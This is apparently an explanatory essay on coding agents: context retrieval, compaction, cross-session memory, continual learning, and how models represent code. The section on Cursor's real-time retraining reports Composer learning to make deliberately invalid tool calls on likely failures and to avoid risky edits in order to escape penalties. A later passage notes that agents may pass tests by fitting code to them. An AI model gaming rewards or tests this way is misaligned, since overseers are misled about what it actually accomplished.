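The researchers also ran mini-SWE-agent with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 59% of the relevant lines and solved 53.0% of the tasks, Devstral 2 found 40% and solved 40.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 31% and solved 36.4%. Models that found more code generally solved more tasks, but with so few models we can't tell whether better search was the cause. Before submitting a solution, each model listed the context it considered essential. Gemini and Devstral left out much of the relevant code they had already found, while GPT-5 and Claude left out much less. These models are from 2025, and newer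 ones may be better at both finding relevant code and keeping it.

### Treating the input as data

Some questions cannot be answered by finding the relevant part of the input, because the answer depends on nearly every line. *Recursive Language Models* proposes a method for these questions. The harness stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes programs that search the input, split it into pieces and call a language model on each piece. The programs store the results in other variables, and the main model sees only a short extract of anything the programs print.

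For example, the model can check 10,000 functions for a certain mistake by writing a loop that sends each one to a smaller model and stores the results, so it doesn't have to read the functions itself. An ordinary agent with subagents has to write each request in its own context, so it can delegate only a few tasks.

The table shows percentage scores for GPT-5 with several methods and for Claude Code with Opus 4.1. The first column is for questions about code projects, and the second is for questions that require several documents out of 1,000. The last two are for the tests from the previous section in which nearly every line, or nearly every pair of entries, matters.

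| Method | CodeQA, 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million | OOLONG, 131,000 | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| Programs without model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
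| Programs that call a model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, up to three levels deep | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input didn't fit in its context window. On the questions about code, the recursive method did about as well as ordinary coding agents that had the input in a file. Most of the gain there comes from keeping the input outside the context, as coding agents already do with a project's files. Model calls inside a program made the biggest difference on OOLONG-Pairs, although that test has only 20 questions. The comparison puts compaction at a disadvantage, because GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, wrote the summaries.

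The method depends on the model's skill at programming. With Qwen3-Coder, the score on CodeQA fell from 66 without model calls to 56 with them and 44 with three levels of them, partly because the model often made syntax errors that spread to the deeper calls. Costs are usually modest, at 11 cents per question for GPT-5 on CodeQA, but a few runs that go badly can cost much more. A follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), no longer requires recursive calls and focuses on choosing the best of several candidate programs.

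### What compaction loses

Compaction controls what stays in the context after search has added to it. In most agents, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the model itself writes the summary used for compaction. Codex works this way, and it warns users that several compactions can make the model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that sessions with at least one compaction averaged 3.7, and that 86.5% of compactions happened in the middle of a job.

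*KVMem* (2026) gives a simple argument that no summary is safe for every purpose. Suppose a developer shortens an expiry time in two sessions but exempts the mobile app in only one of them. If both summaries read "shortened the expiry time", the agent can't later tell from the summary whether the mobile app is exempt. To avoid this, the summary would have to keep every detail that might matter later, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries usually lose exceptions, edge cases and exact numbers first.

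*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on coding tasks and compared summaries with its own method, which never rewrites anything. The method keeps the task description and the latest turns in full, deletes tool results longer than 500 characters, and shortens each older tool call to its name and target. At the next compaction, it discards the previous extract instead of compressing it again. The table shows the share of tasks that Kimi K2.6 solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

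| Context limit | Summaries | Shortened originals |
|---|---|---|
| Full window, no compaction | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5% | 61.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 50.0% |

Scores varied by as much as four points between repeated runs, so only the losses at 8,000 tokens are clearly real. Claude Code with another model had a similar pattern on a newer version of the test. It solved 73.0% of the tasks with its usual 200,000-token limit, 71.0% when summaries held the context to about 45,000 tokens, and 76.7% with shortened originals.

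Deleting a long tool result does little harm because the agent can reopen the file from disk. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a summary can be worse than an obvious gap, because a model with a mostly correct summary treats it as sufficient and doesn't go back to the source.

Compaction helps far more than it hurts in very long jobs. On KernelBench, where the agent tries to speed up programs for graphics processors, Kimi K2.7 without compaction typically filled its 256,000-token window after 99 steps, and its programs ran 1.30 times as fast as the original programs. With compaction, it could continue for 400 steps, and its programs ran 3.47 times as fast with summaries and 3.58 times as fast with shortened original text.

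These tests come from the developers of one of the methods, and they don't cover the risk of losing a requirement that a user adds partway through a session. A benchmark task states all its requirements at the start, where the new method always preserves them. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded contained 9.2 requests on average, and a developer may mention an important exception only once, in the fifth. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a short history may omit such a constraint. It adds that an agent may fail after compaction for unrelated reasons, so a failure in ordinary use is weak evidence that compaction caused it.

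A harness can also keep the full record outside the context. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that starts a new session at each compaction and links it to the old one. The agent can still search everything that happened, but it has to realise that something is missing.

### The selection problem

The sceptic can object more generally that an agent has to understand a program to tell which parts are relevant, so one that doesn't understand it will choose badly what to read, without detecting the mistake.

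This isn't always true. In the refreshToken example, the agent didn't need to understand the whole project, because it could use each result to decide where to look next. Many programming tasks are like this, since code refers to other code by name.

The objection is stronger when no name connects the relevant parts. Suppose every module in a project saves data through a function that also records who made the change, but nobody has written this down as a rule. An agent that adds a module may save its data directly, and the program will still work. The agent could easily write a script to list which modules use the recording function, but only if it already suspects there is a rule. Reading a few neighbouring modules might lead it to suspect one, but no search result will point to the omission.

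Dependencies that exist only at run time are difficult because a text search can miss them. A program may build a function's name by joining "on_" to the name of an event, so that the event "token_refresh" calls on_token_refresh. A search for the full name finds the definition but no callers, so the agent may conclude that the function is unused and delete it.

Defenders of coding agents reply that the agent doesn't have to choose correctly the first time, because compilers and tests expose mistakes. How well this works depends on the mistake:

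| What the agent missed | Will a compiler or type checker report it? | Will tests report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A call to refreshToken that needs the new argument | Yes, in a language that checks arguments | Only if a test runs that call |
| The function that the program calls by a constructed name | Usually not | Only if a test triggers the event |
| The unwritten rule about recording changes | No | Only if someone has written a test for it |

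Tests therefore answer the objection only for the behaviour they cover. They can also hide poor selection. *ContextBench* warns that an agent may pass by trial and error or by fitting its code to the tests, without finding the relevant code. When an agent only answers questions, as in the study by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, no tests run, which helps explain why so many of its failures went unnoticed.

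Agents find roughly half of the relevant lines in projects they have never seen, and they can improve on a first selection by reading further. The evidence therefore doesn't support the strong form of the objection, that a model must understand the whole program before it can select anything useful. The weaker form still holds, because an agent can miss a rule that it has no reason to look for and that no test checks. A newly hired programmer can make the same mistake, but will usually remember the rule in the next task once a colleague has pointed it out. An agent will remember it only if something from the first session carries over.

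## Keeping knowledge from one session to the next

By default very little carries over, because a session leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company such as Anthropic adjusts the weights during training, tests the result and serves it to everyone. This is efficient because one copy of the weights can answer many users at once, whereas a separate copy of the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections would take up 140 gigabytes for each user. Sharing one version is also safer. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that if every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training.

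Suppose an agent tries to fix the login bug by making credentials last longer. The developer rejects this because the company's security team forbids it, and the agent finds another repair. In a new session, the agent can read the accepted repair in the code, but it has no access to the rejected one, the reason for the rejection or the team's habit of consulting security first. It may well propose longer-lasting credentials again.

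### The objection from on-the-job learning

Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, made the best-known version of this objection. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models, such as ones that tidy transcripts and choose clips, and rated the results five out of ten. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. His editors became very good this way. A model, however, begins every session with the same abilities, and the user can only change its instructions.

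Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by notes alone. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher then gives the next student, who has never played, written notes on what went wrong. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play from them. He concedes that models improve within a session. When he rewrites a model's bad paragraphs and shows it the result, its next suggestions get better, but the improvement disappears when the session ends.

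It is less clear that this holds coding agents back. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that few Claude Code users complain that it is unfamiliar with their code base. He argued that a model can read in one session what a new employee takes months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code base works as an external memory, which most jobs lack. Amodei has a commercial interest in his claim, but it is compatible with Patel's. Coding agents could become very good without learning on the job, and the same design could still fail in work that leaves fewer written records.

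### Instruction files

The simplest persistent memory is a text file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read AGENTS.md. The file typically describes the project's layout, tools and style rules. Developers can write it themselves or have an agent generate it. More than 60,000 public projects include one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had a developer-written file, so the researchers also built CTXBENCH, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that had one. Four pairings of agent and model attempted each task once without a file, once with a model-written file and, on CTXBENCH, once with the developers'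 own. The table gives the average cost per task on CTXBENCH.

| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The extra spending made little difference to success rates. Model-written files lowered the average rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on CTXBENCH, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could be due to chance, but developer-written files did significantly better than model-written ones (p = 0.038).

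The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could already find those files by searching.

The study measured whether the code passed its tests, which is a poor measure of whether it followed a team's habits. The researchers had a model rewrite every CTXBENCH task as a precise specification, so the agents needed less background knowledge than they might in ordinary work. The results are good evidence against giving an agent a general overview of the project, but much weaker evidence against giving it a specific rule such as "never extend the life of a credential". Gloaguen and colleagues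 recommend limiting the files to instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere.

### Stores outside the context

An agent whose memory is too large to load in full must store it outside the context and select what to load. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found no persistent memory in five agents, all designed for benchmarks, and some form of it in five others. Cline and Gemini CLI save rules, Codex extracts memories from past sessions, and OpenCode keeps whole sessions in a database.

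*STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured how much material such a store would have to handle. Django, a framework for building websites, contains 6.2 million tokens, about six times the largest context window available. But a bug fix usually involves only a small part of a project. Across 752 fixes in Django, Flask and scikit-learn, the median fix changed two files. In Django, those files and every file directly linked to them by an import typically came to about 115,000 tokens, or 2.7% of the Python code.

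The code for a typical fix therefore fits in today's context windows if the agent can find it. Imports are only a rough guide to what a fix needs and where to look for it. They leave out configuration and documentation, and 47% of the pairs of files that developers changed together had no connection through any chain of imports or matching test names. An agent would have to learn about those connections from the project's history or from experience.

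Sehgal and colleagues argue that this knowledge should be stored as text, because a billion tokens take up 4 gigabytes as text and about 300 terabytes as a KV cache for a 70-billion-parameter model. With compressed attention, at DeepSeek's 890 bytes per token, the cache would shrink to 890 gigabytes, which is still roughly 200 times the size of the text. Text also has the advantage that any later model can read it.

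Stratum is the researchers' proposed store for the structure of the code, the history of its changes and the agents' own experience, including failed attempts. Much of it has not been built. The prototype has text search and four of nine planned tools. A separate speed test with a million artificial entries returned results in about two milliseconds. The part that would decide what to keep in the context is a sketch, and the researchers call its scoring formula a hypothesis.

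In a test of the prototype on eight real bugs, Claude Sonnet investigated each bug and saved notes. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, then received the same symptoms in a new session. Without the notes, Haiku named the faulty file in 6 of 24 attempts. With them, it succeeded in 21 of 24 and used less than a quarter as many input tokens. But Sonnet had already solved all eight bugs, so its notes could contain the answers. The experiment shows that notes can prevent repeated work, but it doesn't test whether experience with one bug helps with another.

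*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) did test that, with 99 bugs and a pool of 300 solved ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 23 bugs without memory and 22 to 24 when given summaries or full records of earlier work, even when the researchers picked the related case for it. Their method condenses each record into a note of about 270 tokens covering the fault's location, its cause, and how the agent fixed and checked it. If the agent fails a check, it briefly sees more detail. Over three rounds, this raised the success rate from 24.9% to 27.6%, which could be chance. It also cut the cost by 17%, a result the researchers consider more reliable.

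*VibeMemBench* (2026) should have favoured memory, because it includes only tasks, 111 in total, where a note from earlier work had helped a reference model. Given the same notes, four of five other models did slightly better and one did the same, but none of the gains was statistically clear. Four existing memory systems, Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM, then built and selected their own notes for three of the models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did worse than with no memory. Most of the losses were small, and only one, a drop of 5.5 points for GLM-5 with Mem0, was statistically clear.

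Both studies also found that a memory that helps a weaker model can harm a stronger one. The stronger model may already be pursuing the right fix when the memory steers it towards the solution to a different bug. If so, memories of this kind may become less useful as models improve.

GitHub (2026) reported better results for its assistant, Copilot. Developers accepted 90% of the changes its coding agent proposed when it had access to memories, compared with 83% when it didn't. The company ran this randomised test on its own product and doesn't give the number of changes, but it reports that the difference is highly significant. Copilot may have gained more than the agents in the benchmarks because of the type of memory it uses. It saves facts about a project, such as the rule that a version number must match in three places. Developers may reject code that passes every test but breaks such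 a rule, so their decisions can reflect a benefit that the benchmarks don't measure.

### Entries that have gone out of date

A saved fact can become false. For example, an agent might record a logging rule from an experimental branch that the team later abandons. Version control lets programmers undo changes to code, but the memory layer doesn't use it, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory. Undoing a change can therefore leave a note that still describes it.

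Copilot stores each memory with references to the lines of code that support it, and the agent must check those lines before relying on the memory. GitHub says memories expire after 28 days. It tested the checks by planting false memories whose references pointed to irrelevant or missing lines, and reports that the agents detected the contradictions and corrected the entries in every case.

This works for facts that are visible in the code. The security team's ban on long-lasting credentials may have no line of code supporting it, and then an agent can't tell from the code whether the ban still applies. There is little controlled evidence about such entries, and Sehgal and colleagues list the damage from wrong notes as a question for future work.

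### Changing the weights

If notes lose too much, an agent could instead keep its whole history in the context. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers fitting six months of work in the window but rejects the idea as unscalable. The Pegatron developer's agents, described in the section on cost, took in about 108 million tokens of new input in 28 days. At that rate, they would take in some 700 million in six months, and a single step that re-read all of it from the cache would cost $350 at Opus prices. He is an exceptionally heavy user, but even a tenth of those tokens would fill 70 of today's largest windows.

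The alternative is to train the model on its experience, and the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old knowledge. This can happen even in a model with only two weights, a and b, which multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so the model correctly returns 2 for the inputs (1, 1). It is then trained to return 3 for (1, 0). Only a affects that answer, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1. The model now returns 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

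Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, so the model could have stored both facts. Training on the two examples together would find those weights, but training on the new one alone can't, because b doesn't affect the error on that example. Developers mix old examples with new ones to limit forgetting, which requires keeping suitable old data and processing it again with every update.

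Another precaution is to freeze the original weights and train a small addition. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 262,144, about 0.4% as many. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

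A company could use LoRA to fine-tune a model on its own code base. The model would pick up the project's names and style, but training on the finished code, like reading it, wouldn't reveal the failed attempts or the reasons behind decisions. Records of past sessions would contain them, but each lesson might appear only once, and current training methods usually need many examples. Removing an outdated lesson would also be harder than deleting a line from a file, and the company would have to repeat the training whenever it switched to a new base model.

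In test-time training, some weights change while the model reads its input. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising occurs, while the core model stays fixed. The linear attention described earlier works similarly. Without decay, Gated DeltaNet's update of its state S is exactly one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, on the error ½|Sk − v|², so the state is in effect a small set of weights that learns as the model reads. The server normally discards this state when the session ends, but could save it. The harder problem is forgetting, which returns because the state's fixed size makes stored items interfere with each other.

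Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, is meant to limit forgetting by giving a model some layers that change immediately and others that stay stable. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but the versions tested had only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The tests measured how well HOPE retained information, but not whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Lead author Ali Behrouz also doubted that it would be enough.

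Cursor, the maker of a popular code editor, works at a much larger scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its Composer model on live use. In each round, which takes about five hours, Cursor gathers billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result for regressions. In a comparison on real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

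The process also taught Composer two bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems by changing the rewards.

Composer shows that something from a session can persist in the weights. But it learns what billions of tokens from many users have in common, so one team's rule would have little influence on it. Jackson and colleagues say they are still exploring versions for particular organisations. Patel's editors, by contrast, can learn from a single remark. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests in a comment on Patel's 2025 post that this is a difference of degree. He argues that people also learn on the job by noticing what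 went well or badly and adjusting, while models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. He says both weaknesses are shrinking.

### Whether reading notes is equivalent to learning

If notes can replace learning, they should help with both facts and skills. A fact here is something a capable reader can act on as soon as it is stated, while a skill is an ability to do better on new cases that no note describes. The table orders the experiments by how directly the notes answered the task, and adds one from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026). In that experiment, a project had two interchangeable login modules, and only a note recorded which one the team had approved. The figures for *VibeMemBench* are averages over the models and memory systems tested.

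| Experiment | What the notes contained | Success without notes | Success with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* | The team's decision | 0% | 100% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | An investigation of the same bug | 25% | 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | A structured record of a related bug | 24.9% | 27.6% |
| *VibeMemBench*, preselected notes | Lessons from other work on the project | 69.6% | 71.9% |
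| *VibeMemBench*, memory systems | Whatever the system selected | 64.0% | 61.6% |

Notes work very well when they state the answer, and how capable the model is hardly matters. In the experiment with two login modules, a frontier model and the much smaller Haiku improved equally. The benefit nearly disappears when the model has to apply a lesson from one problem to another, as one would expect from Patel's argument.

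Another possible explanation is that these models already have considerable general skill at fixing bugs, so they may learn little from one more example. A human programmer might not improve measurably after reading about one related bug either. Patel's editors improved over months, and none of these experiments gave a model months of accumulated notes. A fair test would give one copy of a model its experience as notes, train another copy on the same experience, and compare them on new tasks. The existing evidence shows that current notes transfer little skill, but without such a comparison it doesn't show that new weights would transfer more.

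Patel's own example also suggests that text can carry some skill. His model wrote better paragraphs after he gave it corrections, even though its weights hadn't changed. If the harness saved the corrected paragraphs and loaded them next time, much of the improvement might survive. The saxophone comparison fits less well here, because that student has never played, whereas the model can already write. Patel answers that people compress what they experience instead of keeping a growing pile of exact records, and he thinks this compression helps them generalise.

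Another disadvantage of notes is that the agent has to look them up at the right moment. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an agent that had a store of facts relevant to its task, tools for reading them and explicit guidance on doing so, but never consulted the store in 114 turns. A programmer who has absorbed the rule about credentials is likely to think of it while editing the login code, without deciding to search for it. A harness can imitate this by loading a note whenever the agent opens a certain file, but someone has to anticipate which file should trigger it.

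Even an agent that learned by updating its weights would have to wait for some kinds of experience. As ezyang points out, an engineer can't gain experience of releasing a feature until it has been released, however long that takes. But many copies of an agent working in different companies could pool what they learned.

### What developers have said about releasing it

According to Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei was more cautious in his February interview, where he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two and thought that broad training plus long contexts might achieve most of the benefit without it. Patel had predicted in December 2025 that companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning could take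 another five to ten years.

Cursor's regular retraining fits the modest part of that prediction. Individual users and teams still usually kept knowledge in text files later in 2026. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, describes continual learning as entirely the work of harnesses that insert stored text into the context, often clumsily.

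Safety testing may slow the change. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted in Transformer, warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after its release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If continual learning depends on such a model, Anthropic could solve the technical problem on Amodei's schedule and still not offer the model to the public.

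## Code as a flat sequence of tokens

The sceptic's third premise is that a flat sequence of tokens hides a program's structure. The Python function below illustrates this claim. It takes a list of events from a login system and returns the length of the longest unbroken run of "refresh" events.

```
 1  def longest_run(events):
 2      best = 0
 3      current = 0
 4      for event in events:
 5          if event == "refresh":
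 6              current = current + 1
 7          else:
 8              current = 0
 9          best = max(best, current)
10      return best
```

### One function in three forms

The tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens, usually gives a common word one token and a rarer name several. A typical tokenizer turns this function into roughly 60 tokens, which might begin "def", " longest", "_run", "(", "events", "):". The model receives them as one sequence, in which a line's indentation is a token like any other.

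A parser turns the same text into an abstract syntax tree, which shows how the parts nest:

```
function longest_run(events)
├─ best ← 0
├─ current ← 0
├─ for each event in events
│  ├─ if event == "refresh"
│  │  ├─ then: current ← current + 1
│  │  └─ else: current ← 0
│  └─ best ← max(best, current)
└─ return best
```

Moving line 9 four spaces to the left hardly changes the tokens, but it takes the line out of the loop. The function then returns only the length of the run at the end of the list.

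Further analysis produces a graph of calls and data flow. The call part links longest_run to max, and to every function elsewhere in the project that calls longest_run. The data-flow part links each use of a variable to the lines that may have set its value:

| Use | Where the value may come from |
|---|---|
| current in line 6 | line 3 on the first pass, line 6 or 8 on later ones |
| best in line 9 | line 2 on the first pass, line 9 on later ones |
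| current in line 9 | line 6 or 8 |
| best in line 10 | line 9, or line 2 if the list is empty |

The token sequence leaves all of these links implicit, but the parser started from the same text, so the links within this function can be recovered from it. The objection is right that the input format omits explicit structure, but this does little harm if the model can work the structure out. The objection also assumes that models fail to do so, which has to be tested by experiment.

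### Looking for structure inside the model

Researchers often investigate this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. If the probe can predict a property of unseen code, the vectors contain information about that property. *AST-Probe* (2022) introduced a probing method for recovering whole syntax trees. *DeepCodeProbe* (2024) found that several small models trained on syntax trees did not represent the full syntax of their programming language. It contrasts them with large language models, from which earlier probes had recovered syntactic information with more than 80% accuracy. The small models may have lacked capacity, or their tasks may not have required the full syntax, but giving a model the syntax tree doesn't guarantee that the model retains all of it.

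A probe could succeed even if the model stores only a record of the text, because the probe itself could learn to interpret that record. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) tests for this by changing what the commands of a small programming language mean. The researchers rerun each program under the new meanings and train a new probe to find the new results in the model's original vectors. If the vectors held only a record of the text, the new probe should do as well as the first. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) cites this work as evidence that such models encode a program's current and future state.

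There is evidence of a mechanism by which a transformer can track variables. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs made of assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, mixed with irrelevant ones. The model gave the correct value of a variable more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers then replaced some of its internal vectors with those it produced for a copy of the program that started from a different number, and checked whether the answer changed. In most programs, particular attention heads passed the number along the chain from one assignment to the next, although nobody had built variables into the model. The programs were very simple, however, with chains of at most four steps.

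In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) used real code to probe five open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, for the role a variable plays. The roles come from a classification in the psychology of programming. In `longest_run`, for example, `best` is a "most-wanted holder" because it keeps the best value so far. The probes ranked a variable with a given role above one without it about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered this score by less than two percentage points.

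The probes did worse on edits that removed the role, such as changing line 9 to "best = current". They usually scored the original higher than the edited version, but still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the old role. Pushing the models' internal vectors towards a role while they wrote code had no clear advantage over pushing in random directions, once the code had to pass its tests. The models apparently represent roughly what a variable does, but it is unclear how much they use this information.

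Silva and colleagues probed two open models as they worked as coding agents, in 22,714 runs. The probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They also predicted test results for the code up to about 25 steps later. Planning may explain less of this than it seems to, because the median run contained only two edits, so the code was often unchanged 25 steps later. The probes may also pick up the output of earlier tests, which is in the agent's context.

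A model may fail to use the right information even when it is present. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared short programs that contain a loop with versions that write out the same steps one by one. For each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they checked whether a probe could find the answer. They also moved the layer's vector into a prompt without the code, to see whether the remaining layers could produce the answer from it. On average, this first worked 10.7 layers after the probe first succeeded, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth. The probe could first find the answer at about the same depth for both versions of a program, and the two diverged only afterwards. A wrong answer to one version therefore doesn't show that the model failed to extract the right answer from the text.

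### Renaming variables and rewriting code

Probing requires access to a model's internals, so it can't settle the question for the leading commercial models. Researchers can still change the text of a program without changing what it does, and see whether the model's answers change. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) did this in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* with CruxEval, a benchmark that asks for the output of short Python functions. In one test, they rewrote the code, for example by turning for loops into while loops or adding lines that never run. In a second, they replaced all names with common but unrelated ones. In a third, they left the code alone and changed its inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

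| Model | Original | Rewritten code | New names | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | about 76 | about 76 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 67.8 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 62.9 |

The last column covers a subset of the programs, on which the original scores were within three points of those shown.

GPT-5.2's score fell nearly as much when only the inputs changed as when the names did, so the drop doesn't prove that it relies on names. The published benchmark may have been in its training data. The smaller GPT-5 Nano scored about 97% with both old and new inputs, so not all of OpenAI's models have this problem. Gemini 3 Pro hardly depended on names, at least for short functions. If that result is reliable, it disproves the claim that a model reading flat tokens can't recover what such code does.

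Smaller models can give different results when code is edited without changing its behaviour. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two such models on writing checks for hardware designs. Adding redundant parentheses to a design turned 21.8% of one model's correct results and 27.0% of the other's into errors. Average accuracy can hide this instability. Changing names in the designs raised the second model's overall accuracy by 9.8 points but broke 19.5% of the results it had got right. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) also suggests that names can mislead models as well as help them. With randomised names, models still recognised many algorithms and made fewer false identifications, possibly because a function called "sort" could no longer mislead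 them.

Reordering lines tests more directly whether a model can follow data flow. Lines 2 and 3 of longest_run can be swapped because neither uses the other's variable, but swapping lines 6 and 9 would change the result. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) uses both kinds of swap to test whether models can tell if two programs are equivalent. Both kinds can leave the text equally similar to the original, so a model has to work out which lines depend on each other. As the title indicates, the models often failed.

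### Why plain token models replaced trees and graphs

Earlier researchers gave models the structure directly. code2vec, from 2018, broke a function's syntax tree into paths between its leaves, such as the path in line 6 from "current" up to the assignment and down to "1". It converted each path into a vector and predicted the function's name from a weighted average of the vectors. GraphCodeBERT, a transformer from 2020, processed tokens together with data-flow links like those in the table above. According to *When Names Disappear* (2025), a study of how models depend on names, the added structure improved results in code search, translation, refinement and duplicate detection.

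These designs suited tasks that take finished code and produce a label or vector. An assistant also has to write code, and it often works with unfinished code that may not parse. A tree-based model also needs a parser for every programming language. A token model can process broken code, error messages and the developer's request in the same way, produce ordinary text, and train on far more material. *When Names Disappear* mentions a 2024 method that adds syntax trees to language model training and helps particularly when training data is limited. With enough data, models apparently learn much of this structure from text alone.

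### Adding structure back through tools

Tools around the model have since reintroduced code structure. One example is graph-guided search, which gained only a few percentage points over simpler methods in the tests described earlier.

A language server is the program behind an editor's "go to definition" and "find all references" commands. It resolves names by the language's own rules, so it can distinguish two unrelated functions called refresh, which text search can't. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps agents. In a five-task comparison that included Serena, a toolkit built on language servers, Luk and colleagues found that their own tool used tokens more efficiently. That tool combines symbol names and graph links with text search and embeddings, and also filters long outputs, so its savings can't be credited to structure alone.

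Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *AOCI*, describe an index with one line for each file of a project. The entry for a login component begins "auth.go[WA9JM]", a code for its layer, module, importance, technical features and size. After the code come four fields in condensed language: the file's purpose, related files, interfaces and important design decisions. The researchers gave three models 30 questions about each of four projects, with different background material:

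| Material in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Source code, up to 200,000 tokens | 38.0 |
| Files found by keyword search | 34.4 |
| Syntax skeleton with function signatures and classes | 34.9 |
| Summaries in ordinary language | 35.6 |
| AOCI index | 65.0 |
| The files that contain the answer | 90.1 |

The skeleton, which contains the most purely syntactic information, did no better than keyword search. The researchers then removed parts of the index for one project, where the full version scored 73.5. The score was 73.8 without the codes in brackets, 65.8 without the related files, and 53.5 without the design decisions. Links between files evidently help, but most of the benefit came from decisions that a person or a model had written down.

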